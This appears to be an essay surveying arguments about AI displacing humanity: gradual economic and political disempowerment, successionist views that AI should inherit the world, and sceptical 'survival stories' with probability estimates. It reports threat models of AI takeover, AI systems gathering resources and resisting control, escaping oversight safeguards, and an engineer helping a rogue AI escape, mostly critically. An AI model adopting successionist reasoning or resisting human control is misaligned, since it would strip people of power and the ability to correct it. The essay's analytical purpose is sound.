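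Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous.

Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, are the nearest existing example of states that do not need their people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this example to argue that governments should start taxing AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It goes too far in saying that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous public services but little political power, which is much closer to relative disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one, so good institutions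 can survive a large income that does not come from citizens' work. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army.

### How each loss makes the others worse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread between these systems through the same connections that might let them keep each other in check. Voters might make the state regulate companies, for example, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. Companies that grew rich by replacing people with AI could do the same to stop governments from limiting automation.

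Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them. If they respond by giving voters more direct power over the government, AI-made media that sways voters will have more influence on policy. A country could refuse to automate its economy and army, but it might then fall behind countries that do.

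Even if AI displaces humanity gradually, workers in some industries may lose their jobs suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how an industry's firms change as AI improves. In one case, firms steadily reduce the share of people they employ. In the other, every firm is either all human or all machine, and a small improvement in AI can wipe out the human firms at once. An industry of the second kind could look safe until shortly before its workers lost their jobs, which would leave them little time to organize.

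### When work pays less than survival costs

Competition for land and energy could make it impossible to live on a wage. Suppose an AI system can do a year of Ana's work for $1,000, so no employer will pay her more than that. To stay alive, she needs $200 of energy and the food from a plot of land that rents for $100 (machines do the farming at almost no cost). She has $700 left over.

Demand for AI then grows until solar companies that power data centres offer $4,000 a year for the same plot. Anyone who wants to grow food there must match that price, so Ana now needs $4,200 a year. Her wage has not changed, but she can no longer afford to live on it. What happens to her depends on what else she has:

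| Ana's situation | Income | Cost of staying alive | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her wage | $1,000 | $4,200 | −$3,200 |
| Wage, and she owns the plot | $5,000 | $4,200 | $800 |
| Wage, and the state pays her $4,000 | $5,000 | $4,200 | $800 |

She is equally well off whether she owns the plot or receives the payment, but as an owner she relies on the state to protect her property, while as a recipient she relies on it to keep paying her.

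Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the argument with a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ

*L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is *aAL*ᵃ⁻¹*K*ᵇ. If land is scarce, *a* + *b* is less than 1. If *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 and AI increases both labour and capital a hundredfold, the wage is multiplied by 100⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.63. Technology would have to improve by about 58% to keep wages where they were.

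Technology might improve by much more than that, and Epoch AI thinks wages could well rise for many years. But innovation must eventually run into physical limits, and land and energy will remain scarce. The essay's guess is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. He finds that labour's share of income would fall towards zero, but that total wages would stay above their level before AGI. He reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as much there as they used to, so an efficient market would have to pay them at least that much. As he says, this reasoning fails if other resources are scarce. People in the zone would then have to outbid AI companies for those resources, and might not be able to afford farmland,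 for example.

The disagreement about wages is therefore largely about whether technology can make land and energy plentiful faster than AI uses them up. Restrepo thinks AGI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that even if it did not, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That would benefit people who own land, but not Ana if she is a tenant.

### Comparative advantage and the fate of horses

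Economists often object that people would still have a comparative advantage in something. Even if AI were better at every task, it would pay to use AI where its lead was greatest and leave other work to people. Epoch AI replies that this principle shows only that both sides gain from trade, not that people gain enough to live on. Ana has a comparative advantage, but the job it gets her pays only $1,000. The reply is correct, but it shows only that wages could fall below subsistence. Whether they would depends again on land, energy and technology.

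People who make this case usually compare human workers to horses. For a time, railways increased the demand for horses, which carried goods to and from stations. Then tractors and lorries became able to do nearly all of the work horses did. A horse could still pull a cart, but the work was no longer worth the cost of feeding and stabling it, and owners bred far fewer horses. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which human wages likewise rise as automation advances, then collapse shortly before it is complete.

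The comparison with horses fails in an important respect, because people own the world's land and companies and run its governments. Horses did not own the farms or the tractors, and they could not vote, go to court or start a political party. Their owners decided how many of them would be born. The history of horses shows what can happen to those who have nothing but their labour, but it would apply to all of humanity only if people first lost their property and political power.

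### Ownership and transfers

People could therefore prosper without wages. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people have other income, such as from investments. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart in which job losses leave people unable to afford basic needs. That step holds only for people who have neither enough property nor enough support from others.

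However, many people own almost nothing. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think full automation would probably lead to ever-increasing inequality. In the past, the growth of wealth partly limited itself, because hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them. Robots would remove this limit. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) replies that the forecast combines many separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax on capital.

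Even if a thousand families owned everything, human beings would still direct civilization. AI would replace humanity only if those owners lost control too. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners began the industrial revolution rich and well connected but lost power to entrepreneurs. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, adds that kings once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. Owners of AI companies might similarly leave more and more decisions to systems they could not understand, until they still legally owned the companies but no longer controlled them.

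These examples support relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. Many aristocrats kept their houses and lived well, and even kings without power often kept their palaces. They lost power to other people, who had some reason to respect property rights because they relied on the same laws. AI systems might not depend on human property law.

### Law, voting and resistance

Citizens could vote to keep people in important jobs, or ban AI systems from owning property. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures but expect them to be stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they will gain by getting round it. Votes would also have less influence if politicians came to rely on AI systems to draft laws and to explain what existing laws mean.

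In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks this account makes people too passive. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. English textile workers resisted mechanization by smashing power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. The people whose jobs AI threatens now are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organizing.

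Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy. He expects the largest disruptions to come partly from people's reactions to AI they believe is coming, and he calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

This is good evidence against a smooth and peaceful decline, but it doesn't show that people would win. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and revolts are easier while soldiers can refuse to fire, so people would have to resist before AI replaced workers and soldiers. Differences between countries would help only if the more cautious ones could stay competitive or persuade the others to join them.

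### Could aligned AI advisers stop the drift?

AI systems aligned with the people they serve could warn them about this displacement. Kulveit and colleagues agree that AI delegates might help people defend their interests, but they think aligning individual systems is not enough. Suppose a company director asks an honest AI adviser whether to replace the staff. The adviser might answer that everyone would be better off if all companies kept their staff, but that this company will go bankrupt if it alone does so. The director may then replace the staff, which saves the company but makes the overall problem worse.

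However, besides giving warnings, good advisers could help thousands of companies, or a few governments, negotiate an agreement and check that everyone kept to it. This objection deserves more attention than it gets, because coordination is the main obstacle in the whole argument. It holds only if companies and governments want an agreement, and if advisers good enough to negotiate one arrive before people have lost the power to enforce it.

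Advice can also transfer control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI system that can do nothing but talk. Put simply, a person's behaviour at time *t* is a mixture:

behaviour = (1 − εₜ) × own habits + εₜ × advice

Here εₜ is the share of behaviour that follows the advice, and following the advice today increases that share tomorrow. The model measures a person's power by what they could still guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser said. Someone who starts by asking about one decision in ten and ends up asking about nine in ten may have a better life at every stage, but would be much worse off if the adviser changed. The model includes a credit for a benevolent adviser, which offsets some of the lost power. It shows how advice could become control but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

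*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot use, suggests that competition could spread the problem. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, more and more important work will drift away from what people want, even with a person nominally in charge.

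### From disempowerment to extinction

Humanity could lose its influence and still survive, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction because people need substantial resources, which a competitive AI economy might put to other uses. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive disempowerment for long.

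Extinction needs an additional argument. In Ana's world, the price of land rises until she cannot buy food, but someone could still give her food. If the economy had grown a hundredfold, 1% of its output would equal everything produced today. Scarce land would make it more expensive to set aside a share for people, but still possible. Humans would go extinct only if no AI system or remaining human owner set aside even a small share for them, and no group anywhere could hold on to enough land to feed itself.

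The AI researcher Andrew Critch has proposed a mechanism that does not depend on prices. Kulveit and colleagues quote his estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to its extinction. Automated industries would first become self-sustaining without people. Pollution, resource depletion or war could then kill everyone, because the industries would no longer need a planet humans can live on. The 50% is a personal judgement, but people can check whether industry still needs human workers. As long as it does, the economy would collapse if everyone died.

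## The case that AI successors would be acceptable or good

Most people who warn that AI could end or displace humanity assume that this would be terrible, and so do most people who think the danger is exaggerated. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the danger is manageable and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

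Successionists disagree with both men about values. In *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026), Sigal Samuel describes them as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand it the world, even if humans then went extinct.

### Who holds which version

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave this view its best-known metaphor in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected intelligent machines to take over from biological life and welcomed this because they would be "the children of our minds", a phrase that Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes. Parents expect their children to outlive them and are usually glad if the children do better than they did.

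Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, also compares AI systems to children. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* presents AI as the next big step in the development of the universe, which people should embrace with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people will understand the intelligence they design and so be able to change it. His description of designed intelligence does not fit present AI systems very well, since their developers cannot reliably tell what goals the systems have.

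Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view. The physicist Max Tegmark recounts in his book *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page argued with Elon Musk at a party and accused him of being "speciesist", that is, of treating some forms of life as inferior just because they were made of silicon. Tegmark's account of a private conversation is weaker evidence of Page's views than Sutton's own talks are of Sutton's.

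Daniel Faggella, host of the podcast *The Trajectory*, would accept only a "worthy successor", meaning a posthuman intelligence that deserves to steer the future. His series on the subject includes the interview *Joscha Bach*. According to Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Faggella thinks people are morally obliged to create a species better than their own and then make way for it. The cosmologist Martin Rees would have humans make way for AIs if they are conscious, and the title of Faggella's interview *Martin Rees* includes the line "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

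Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. One of its founding texts is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and a writer known as bayeslord. They declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They also say that intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars, although they attribute this post-humanism only to parts of the movement.

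Many people want posthumans to exist but don't want AI to replace them personally. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that most Silicon Valley figures who look forward to posthumans want them to be transformed humans who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. The investor Peter Thiel seems to be an example. Torres (2025) recounts in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that when an interviewer asked Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated at length before saying yes. He added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

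Torres objects to the word "successionism" because it hides how much successionists have in common with people who expect to live on as uploads. In both cases, something else would replace *Homo sapiens*. But someone who expects to be uploaded hopes to survive, while a successionist may be content to die.

People don't always make clear which of these they mean. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system). Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this to mean that AI should replace humans. Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to humans afterwards.

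### Inevitable, permissible or desirable

Successionists make three claims that need separate support: that succession is inevitable, that it is permissible, and that it is desirable. Sutton gave Patel an argument in four steps for the first:

1. Humanity has no government or consensus that could decide how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
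4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps but pointed out that they allow for many different futures. The steps don't even imply that AI will replace humans, because Sutton's conclusion is that either AI or augmented humans will succeed present humans. The first step shows that a permanent ban on superintelligence would be hard to arrange, but countries have held back from human cloning without a world government. The fourth can be doubted for the same reason as the second-species argument, which is that intelligence does not generally bring dominance.

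Even if succession were inevitable, it might still be bad. Death is inevitable, but doctors don't conclude that they should hasten it. The e/acc *Notes* come close to that inference when they recommend following the "will of the universe", meaning a supposed thermodynamic tendency towards civilizations that capture more energy. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil.

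A more modest claim is that succession is permissible, meaning that people would do nothing wrong by letting AI take over, whether or not the result was better. Sutton told Patel that people should not feel entitled to a good future just because they were here first. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", and that most people have no influence over nuclear weapons or governments anyway.

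Patel answered that things were going badly under the tsar too, but that a Russian would have been wise to ask what kind of change was proposed before supporting it. He suggested that people should at least try to give AI systems good values, as parents do with children. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone can agree on, but he agreed that any change should be voluntary, which is a demanding condition.

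### The argument from the value of minds

The third claim, that succession is desirable, needs a positive reason to prefer a world run by AI. The main argument can be put like this:

1. A life has value because of the mind that lives it: what it feels, understands, creates and cares about. Its species and the material it is made of do not matter in themselves.
2. AI systems could have minds of this kind.
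3. Their lives could be much better than human lives, and there could be far more of them.
4. A future that belonged to such systems could therefore be much better than a human one.

The first premise is more plausible than it may sound. It would be wrong to torture intelligent and affectionate aliens, whatever their DNA. Most people also think it is wrong to rank human beings by ancestry. Successionists ask why ranking beings by species should be any different.

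In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers the third premise by asking whether some being's life could deserve priority over a human's, in the way most people think a human's deserves priority over a frog's. One possible argument is that if humans matter more than frogs because they have richer pleasures and pains, a machine capable of vastly more happiness than any human might matter more still. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to find another reason to rank humans above frogs, or deny that there is a ranking.

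Digital minds could far outnumber humans because they would not need farmland or air and could live around distant stars. Longtermists have estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ digital people.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, the successors would have to be conscious, or at least have whatever else gives a mind value. Lavazza and Vilaça, who would turn to artificial successors only if humanity were about to die out anyway, say the successors should be at least conscious or rational. Second, their lives would have to go well, because a galaxy of miserable minds would be worse than an empty one. Third, in many versions of the argument, they would have to care about something people can recognise as worthwhile, and few successionists would be satisfied with a blissfully happy machine that cared only about making paperclips.

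Forethought, a research organisation, gives some reasons not to make the last condition too strict. Human values will probably change greatly over long periods even without AI, so unfamiliar values are not a drawback unique to handing over to AI systems that pursue the good. The future may also turn out badly if people stay in charge, and a handover would only have to be better than that.

But the argument from the value of minds is a much better argument for creating AI minds than for replacing humans with them. If happy digital minds are good, people can create them and stay alive. Forethought itself suggests a compromise in which present values govern the nearby region of space, and distant regions go to whatever has the most value. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so keeping the Sun for humans would deny the successors at most one hundred-billionth of the galaxy's stars.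 To justify replacement, a successionist has to show that humans and AI minds could not live side by side, or that even this tiny share would be too much to give up.

### Three views of extinction, applied to one case

Existential ethics is the study of whether human extinction would be bad or wrong, and why. Torres distinguishes three main positions, which lead to different conclusions about succession.

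Suppose an AI system kills everyone instantly and painlessly in their sleep. Conscious AI systems then flourish for millions of years and continue human science and art. In a second version, the system uses honest argument to persuade everyone to have no children, and the last people die of old age.

On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the process of going extinct, which can involve suffering or early death. Nobody suffers in the first version, so whether it is bad depends on whether death harms the person who dies. Followers of the Greek philosopher Epicurus say it does not, because the dead no longer exist to be harmed. Nearly everyone else would count eight billion early deaths as an enormous harm, which the happiness of the successors does not reduce. On equivalence views, nothing bad happens in the second version.

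On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because it prevents everything that later generations would have enjoyed or achieved. Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another 10 million years with a steady population and 100-year lives, 500 trillion more people would be born, which is 62,500 times the number alive today.

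A successor could make up for much of this loss. Under total utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by the sum of well-being in it, 500 trillion equally happy AI lives would fully make up for the missing human lives. If the successors were happier or more numerous, the first version would be better than human survival, despite the eight billion deaths. On other further-loss views, AI lives would make up for less of the loss. Someone who values human friendship, dance and jokes for their own sake would count them as lost even if AI systems had excellent equivalents.

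Pro-extinctionist views hold that it would be better if humanity no longer existed. The philosopher David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. He rejects killing, as most pro-extinctionists do, but he would welcome the end of human births in the second version. He would have much less reason to welcome the successors, because on his view it would have been better not to create them either if they can feel pain. Pro-extinctionists who want to protect nature would object if the successors covered the land with data centres.

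| View | Everyone dies painlessly | Everyone chooses to have no children | Effect of the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, unless death harms nobody | Not bad | None |
| Further-loss | Very bad, but possibly outweighed | Bad if something of value ends with humans | Can make up some or all of the loss |
| Pro-extinctionist | Usually wrong to bring about, but the human-free world is better | Good | Can spoil the result |

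Successionism therefore has little in common with the older pessimism that wanted an end to conscious life. It fits best with further-loss views, especially total utilitarianism, which also supplies some of the strongest arguments for preventing extinction. Under total utilitarianism, an empty future looks like a catastrophe because it would contain no happiness, so a future full of happy machines can look like a success.

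### Could "we" include AI systems?

A successionist can also deny that humanity would be gone. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, points out that people who warn of an existential risk "to us" rarely explain who "we" are. The answer depends on what kind of thing a person fundamentally is, a question philosophers call personal ontology.

Animalists say that each of us is a living organism. On this view, no non-biological AI system could be one of us, so a takeover that destroyed humans would be an existential catastrophe for us however well the AI systems lived. Even animalists may want to count some species other than *Homo sapiens* as "us". If our descendants evolved into a new species that still read our books and spoke our languages, many people would say that we had survived. Sauchelli therefore considers a broader group, made up of *Homo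 sapiens* and any other organisms properly related to it.

Supporters of the psychological approach say that we are minds. If surgeons moved your brain into another body and your memories and character went with it, many people would say that you had moved too. Sauchelli describes a case in which a ruined environment forces people to replace everything except their brains and nerves with artificial parts. An animalist has to say that humanity has died out, even though everyone is still walking around and remembers the operation.

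Whether an AI system could be one of us on the psychological approach depends on what a mind requires. If consciousness requires living tissue, an ordinary computer could not qualify. According to functionalism, a mind consists of the right pattern of causes and effects, whatever it is made of, so an AI system could qualify if it had the relevant kinds of mental states. Sauchelli concludes that some scenarios in which only superintelligent systems survive need not be existential catastrophes for us. For example, an engineered plague might kill every human but leave the AI systems, which did not cause it, still running.

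Some definitions of existential catastrophe lead to the same conclusion more directly. Nick Bostrom's influential definition refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent destruction of its potential. An AI successor would be intelligent and come from Earth. If it killed every human being, that would be the largest mass murder in history, but it would not count as an existential catastrophe under this definition if the AI flourished.

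This is a reason to be careful with definitions, but it gives people alive today little reason to welcome an AI takeover. Even if functionalism is true and the successors count as "us", they would be different individuals with none of your memories. Their survival would no more keep you alive than your neighbour's would. An upload might be different, because it would at least share your memories and character. Sauchelli doubts that any present AI system is one of us, because it is unclear whether digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that human identity involves.

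### The dead, the childless and those who refuse

The most obvious objection to succession is that it could involve killing people. Under most moral theories other than the simplest forms of utilitarianism, it is wrong to kill an innocent person to make room for a happier one, and killing eight billion people instead of one does not obviously change that.

Sutton's remarks on this point are hard to reconcile. He told Patel that change should be voluntary. But in a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, David A. Price asked him whether he would be at peace with AI systems that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". That may well be true, but destroying DNA is not what makes murder wrong. He also asked whether parents would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong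 thing. Parents normally wouldn't, but they would want some protection if the child was planning to kill them.

Successionists can avoid this objection by supporting only a peaceful succession, in which people gradually stop having children. But a peaceful succession could still happen without people's consent. A secret sterilization programme, for example, would kill nobody but would wrong everyone who wanted a child. An open vote would not solve the problem, since a majority has no right to forbid a minority to have children. It is also unclear whether people would be choosing freely if the arguments for succession came from a superintelligence that could persuade them of anything.

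If everyone were free to choose, some people would almost certainly continue to have children. The Amish, for example, are unlikely to stop because AI can do creative work better than people. A voluntary succession would therefore probably leave some humans alive, as a minority in a world run by AI systems. Few of the objections to killing apply to that outcome, although humans could still permanently lose their influence.

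### What if nobody is home?

Rees's condition is that the successors be conscious, and nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is. If the successors felt nothing, humanity would have given way to a universe of machines whose activity was good for no one. The e/acc *Notes* dismiss this worry, claiming that such "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but give no evidence for the claim. Competition might just as easily favour systems that do the same work without the feelings.

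A successionist could reply that a small chance of an enormous benefit is worth taking. Suppose that a human future is worth 100 units, and that a future of AI successors is worth 10,000 if they are conscious and nothing if they are not. The AI future then has the higher expected value if the probability of consciousness is above 1%. If it were worth something like 10⁵⁸ units, almost any probability would be enough.

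This reply proves too much, because it would also justify handing the world to any device with a minute chance of being blissful. It also leaves out the option of waiting. Humans can study consciousness first and create successors later. If humans go extinct and the successors turn out to feel nothing, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Given how long the universe will last, a few centuries of research would only slightly reduce the benefit that successionists hope for.

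Lavazza and Vilaça see some point in unconscious successors if humanity is doomed anyway, because the successors could preserve human knowledge for any extraterrestrials who arrived later. This argument supports creating them only as a last resort, not as replacements for a humanity that could have survived.

### The value of human continuity

Some people would object to replacement even if the successors were happy, wise and certainly conscious. *Why I am not a successionist* compares two ways in which chimpanzees might be replaced by a more intelligent species. In the first, some of their descendants slowly evolve into humans. In the second, which is closer to replacement by AI, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees, and take over the planet.

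The e/acc *Notes* reply that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had feared evolutionary change. This is a fair answer to someone who wants humanity to stay exactly as it is, but not to someone who accepts change as long as it happens to our own descendants. Sutton instead thinks people can choose whether to regard AI systems as their offspring and feel proud, or as alien and feel horrified. If this really is a choice, people who regard them as alien are not making a mistake.

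The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. People who love a forest don't want it replaced with a better one. Parents would not exchange their children for more talented ones, and they don't need to prove that their children are worth more than anyone else's. Humans could be partial to humanity in the same way, without believing that they are the best possible species.

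A successionist can answer that partiality has limits. Parents may feed their own children first, but they may not oppress other people's children. If conscious AI systems come to exist, humans may be justified by partiality in protecting their own survival and homes, but hardly in claiming the whole universe or enslaving the AI systems. People's attachments could also change. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* calls it crazy to replace everyone with copies of a present-day chatbot, which could not even keep itself running, but can imagine people coming to see a much later AI system as compassionate, intelligent and poetic, and feeling differently about being succeeded by it.

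*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, explains the view's appeal in psychological terms. People who expect AI to overtake them may feel grief at becoming obsolete, dread of catastrophe and a wish to be on the winning side, and successionism lets them see the outcome as good. This may explain why the idea spreads, but a comforting belief can still be true. Self-interest could also bias people against successionism, since humans have an obvious motive for concluding that humans matter most.

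### How many people want this?

No survey seems to have counted successionists, so the evidence is mostly impressions. Shapiro, who used to hold the view himself, describes a "growing, but still small" group of supporters. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has spent time among AI developers in Silicon Valley, found a range of motives for building advanced AI, and only a few people went as far as hoping for a world of machines (*Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*). Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* says in its text that some are "pretty okay" with the prospect, which is weaker than the hope its headline claims.

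Larger estimates of support usually concern a weaker view called "handoverism", the belief that humanity should give an extremely powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a leading AI company who expected humans to lose power permanently to a hopefully benevolent AI. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, and adds that the idea is extremely unpopular with the general public. The percentage is one observer's guess, and people who want a benevolent AI to look after humanity hope that humans will survive.

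According to the title of Williams's post, the chief executive of Anthropic has rejected handoverism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that most AI companies know a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan for a superintelligence. The only alternative he considers no worse than a handover is not building a superintelligence.

Even a few successionists in the right jobs at an AI company could be a problem. In a summary by Qureshi, Sun argues that so few people can build frontier AI that their personal beliefs could affect decisions for the whole of civilization. One engineer who thought a rogue AI system deserved its freedom could help it escape.

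## The case that the danger is remote or the wrong priority

Successionists and the people they alarm mostly agree that AI could take humanity's place. Sceptics doubt it, for reasons that sometimes conflict. Some think AI will never become powerful enough, while others expect very powerful AI but think people will manage to live with it. Other critics object less to the forecast than to the attention it gets, because AI is already harming people in ways that are easier to prove.

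*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), classifies the ways humanity could survive. It starts from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise is false, and the paper describes two ways each could fail. Sceptics usually point out that stories of destruction are speculative. This is also true of stories of survival, so confident sceptics need to defend their view too.

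"Destroy" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not cover a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people free in their private lives. The period is a few thousand years, much longer than most forecasts consider.

### Four survival stories

In a *technical plateau*, researchers never learn to build AI systems that could threaten humanity, because the science is too hard. Some defenders of this scenario say that "superintelligence" makes no sense, because intelligence consists of many abilities that can't be combined into a single quantity. But a machine that had a person's thoughts a trillion times faster would be formidable whatever we called it. Millions of AI systems no smarter than people could also be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the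 armed forces. Other defenders expect language models never to learn to plan, or developers to run out of human text to train them on. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that such obstacles may matter for decades, but that one would have to last for millennia for this scenario to hold.

In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans research that would make AI too powerful. People would have to agree that the danger is real, give up large profits, trust their rivals to do the same, and keep the ban in place. Accidents can turn people against a technology, as the Hindenburg disaster did with airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal. Fear of unemployment has rarely led to lasting bans, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law passed partly because of worries about automation.

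In this story, safety research could make extinction more likely by preventing an accident that might have led to a ban. Suppose a safety technique stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody is frightened enough to ban anything, developers carry on, and a later system gets past the technique and destroys humanity. Without the technique, the city would have been lost, but the survivors might have banned the research in time. Cappelen and colleagues recommend preparing to turn an accident into a ban if one happens, but they do not recommend causing one.

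The third story, *alignment*, requires only that AI systems have no reason to destroy people. They might care about nothing but abstruse mathematics, or fly off into space. However, companies want AI workers that help them beat other firms, so the work would involve some conflict with people. A system indifferent to people could also have Bostrom's instrumental reasons to gather resources and resist control. And if a system did fly off, its developers would have nothing to sell, so they would build another one that stayed.

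The philosopher Rory Svarc objects that conflict need not end in destruction, since states are often in conflict without wiping each other out. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree in part in their replies to critics, but point out that states show restraint partly because their enemies can retaliate. People might be unable to deter an AI system far more powerful than they are.

*Oversight* means that people can reliably detect and disable any system that sets out to destroy them. Human supervisors, lie detectors for AI and shutdown switches all fail occasionally, and small risks add up. If the chance that a system escapes these safeguards is 1 in 10,000 each year, the chance of disaster is about 1% over a century and 26% over 3,000 years. AI could help improve the safeguards, but systems may gain a new ability before there is a safeguard against it. When safeguards work, developers are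 also tempted to build more powerful systems.

This argument depends heavily on the long period it covers, so a sceptic who claims only that AI will not destroy humanity this century can accept most of it.

### Multiplying the stories

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection and calculate the chance that all of them fail:

P(destruction) = P(*T* fails) × P(*C* fails | *T* fails) × P(*A* fails | *T*, *C* fail) × P(*O* fails | *T*, *C*, *A* fail)

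*T* and *C* are the technical and cultural plateaus, *A* is alignment and *O* is oversight. The vertical bar means "given that", so each layer gets the probability it would have if the earlier ones had already failed. They work through the sum for several imaginary people:

| Chance that each story succeeds, if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
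|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

The pessimist and the strong optimist differ by a factor of nine on each story, but by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. Probabilities between 5% and 25% for each story give a chance of destruction between 32% and 81% (the paper misstates the lower figure as 24%).

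Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus will save humanity. To keep the total risk below 5%, alignment and oversight together must have more than a 75% chance of saving it in the remaining cases, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. They call this a strong commitment, but alignment and oversight already provide 75% if each has an even chance of working. People who think the risk is negligible need much more confidence. To get down to 0.1%, someone who trusted all four stories equally would have to give each about an 82% chance.

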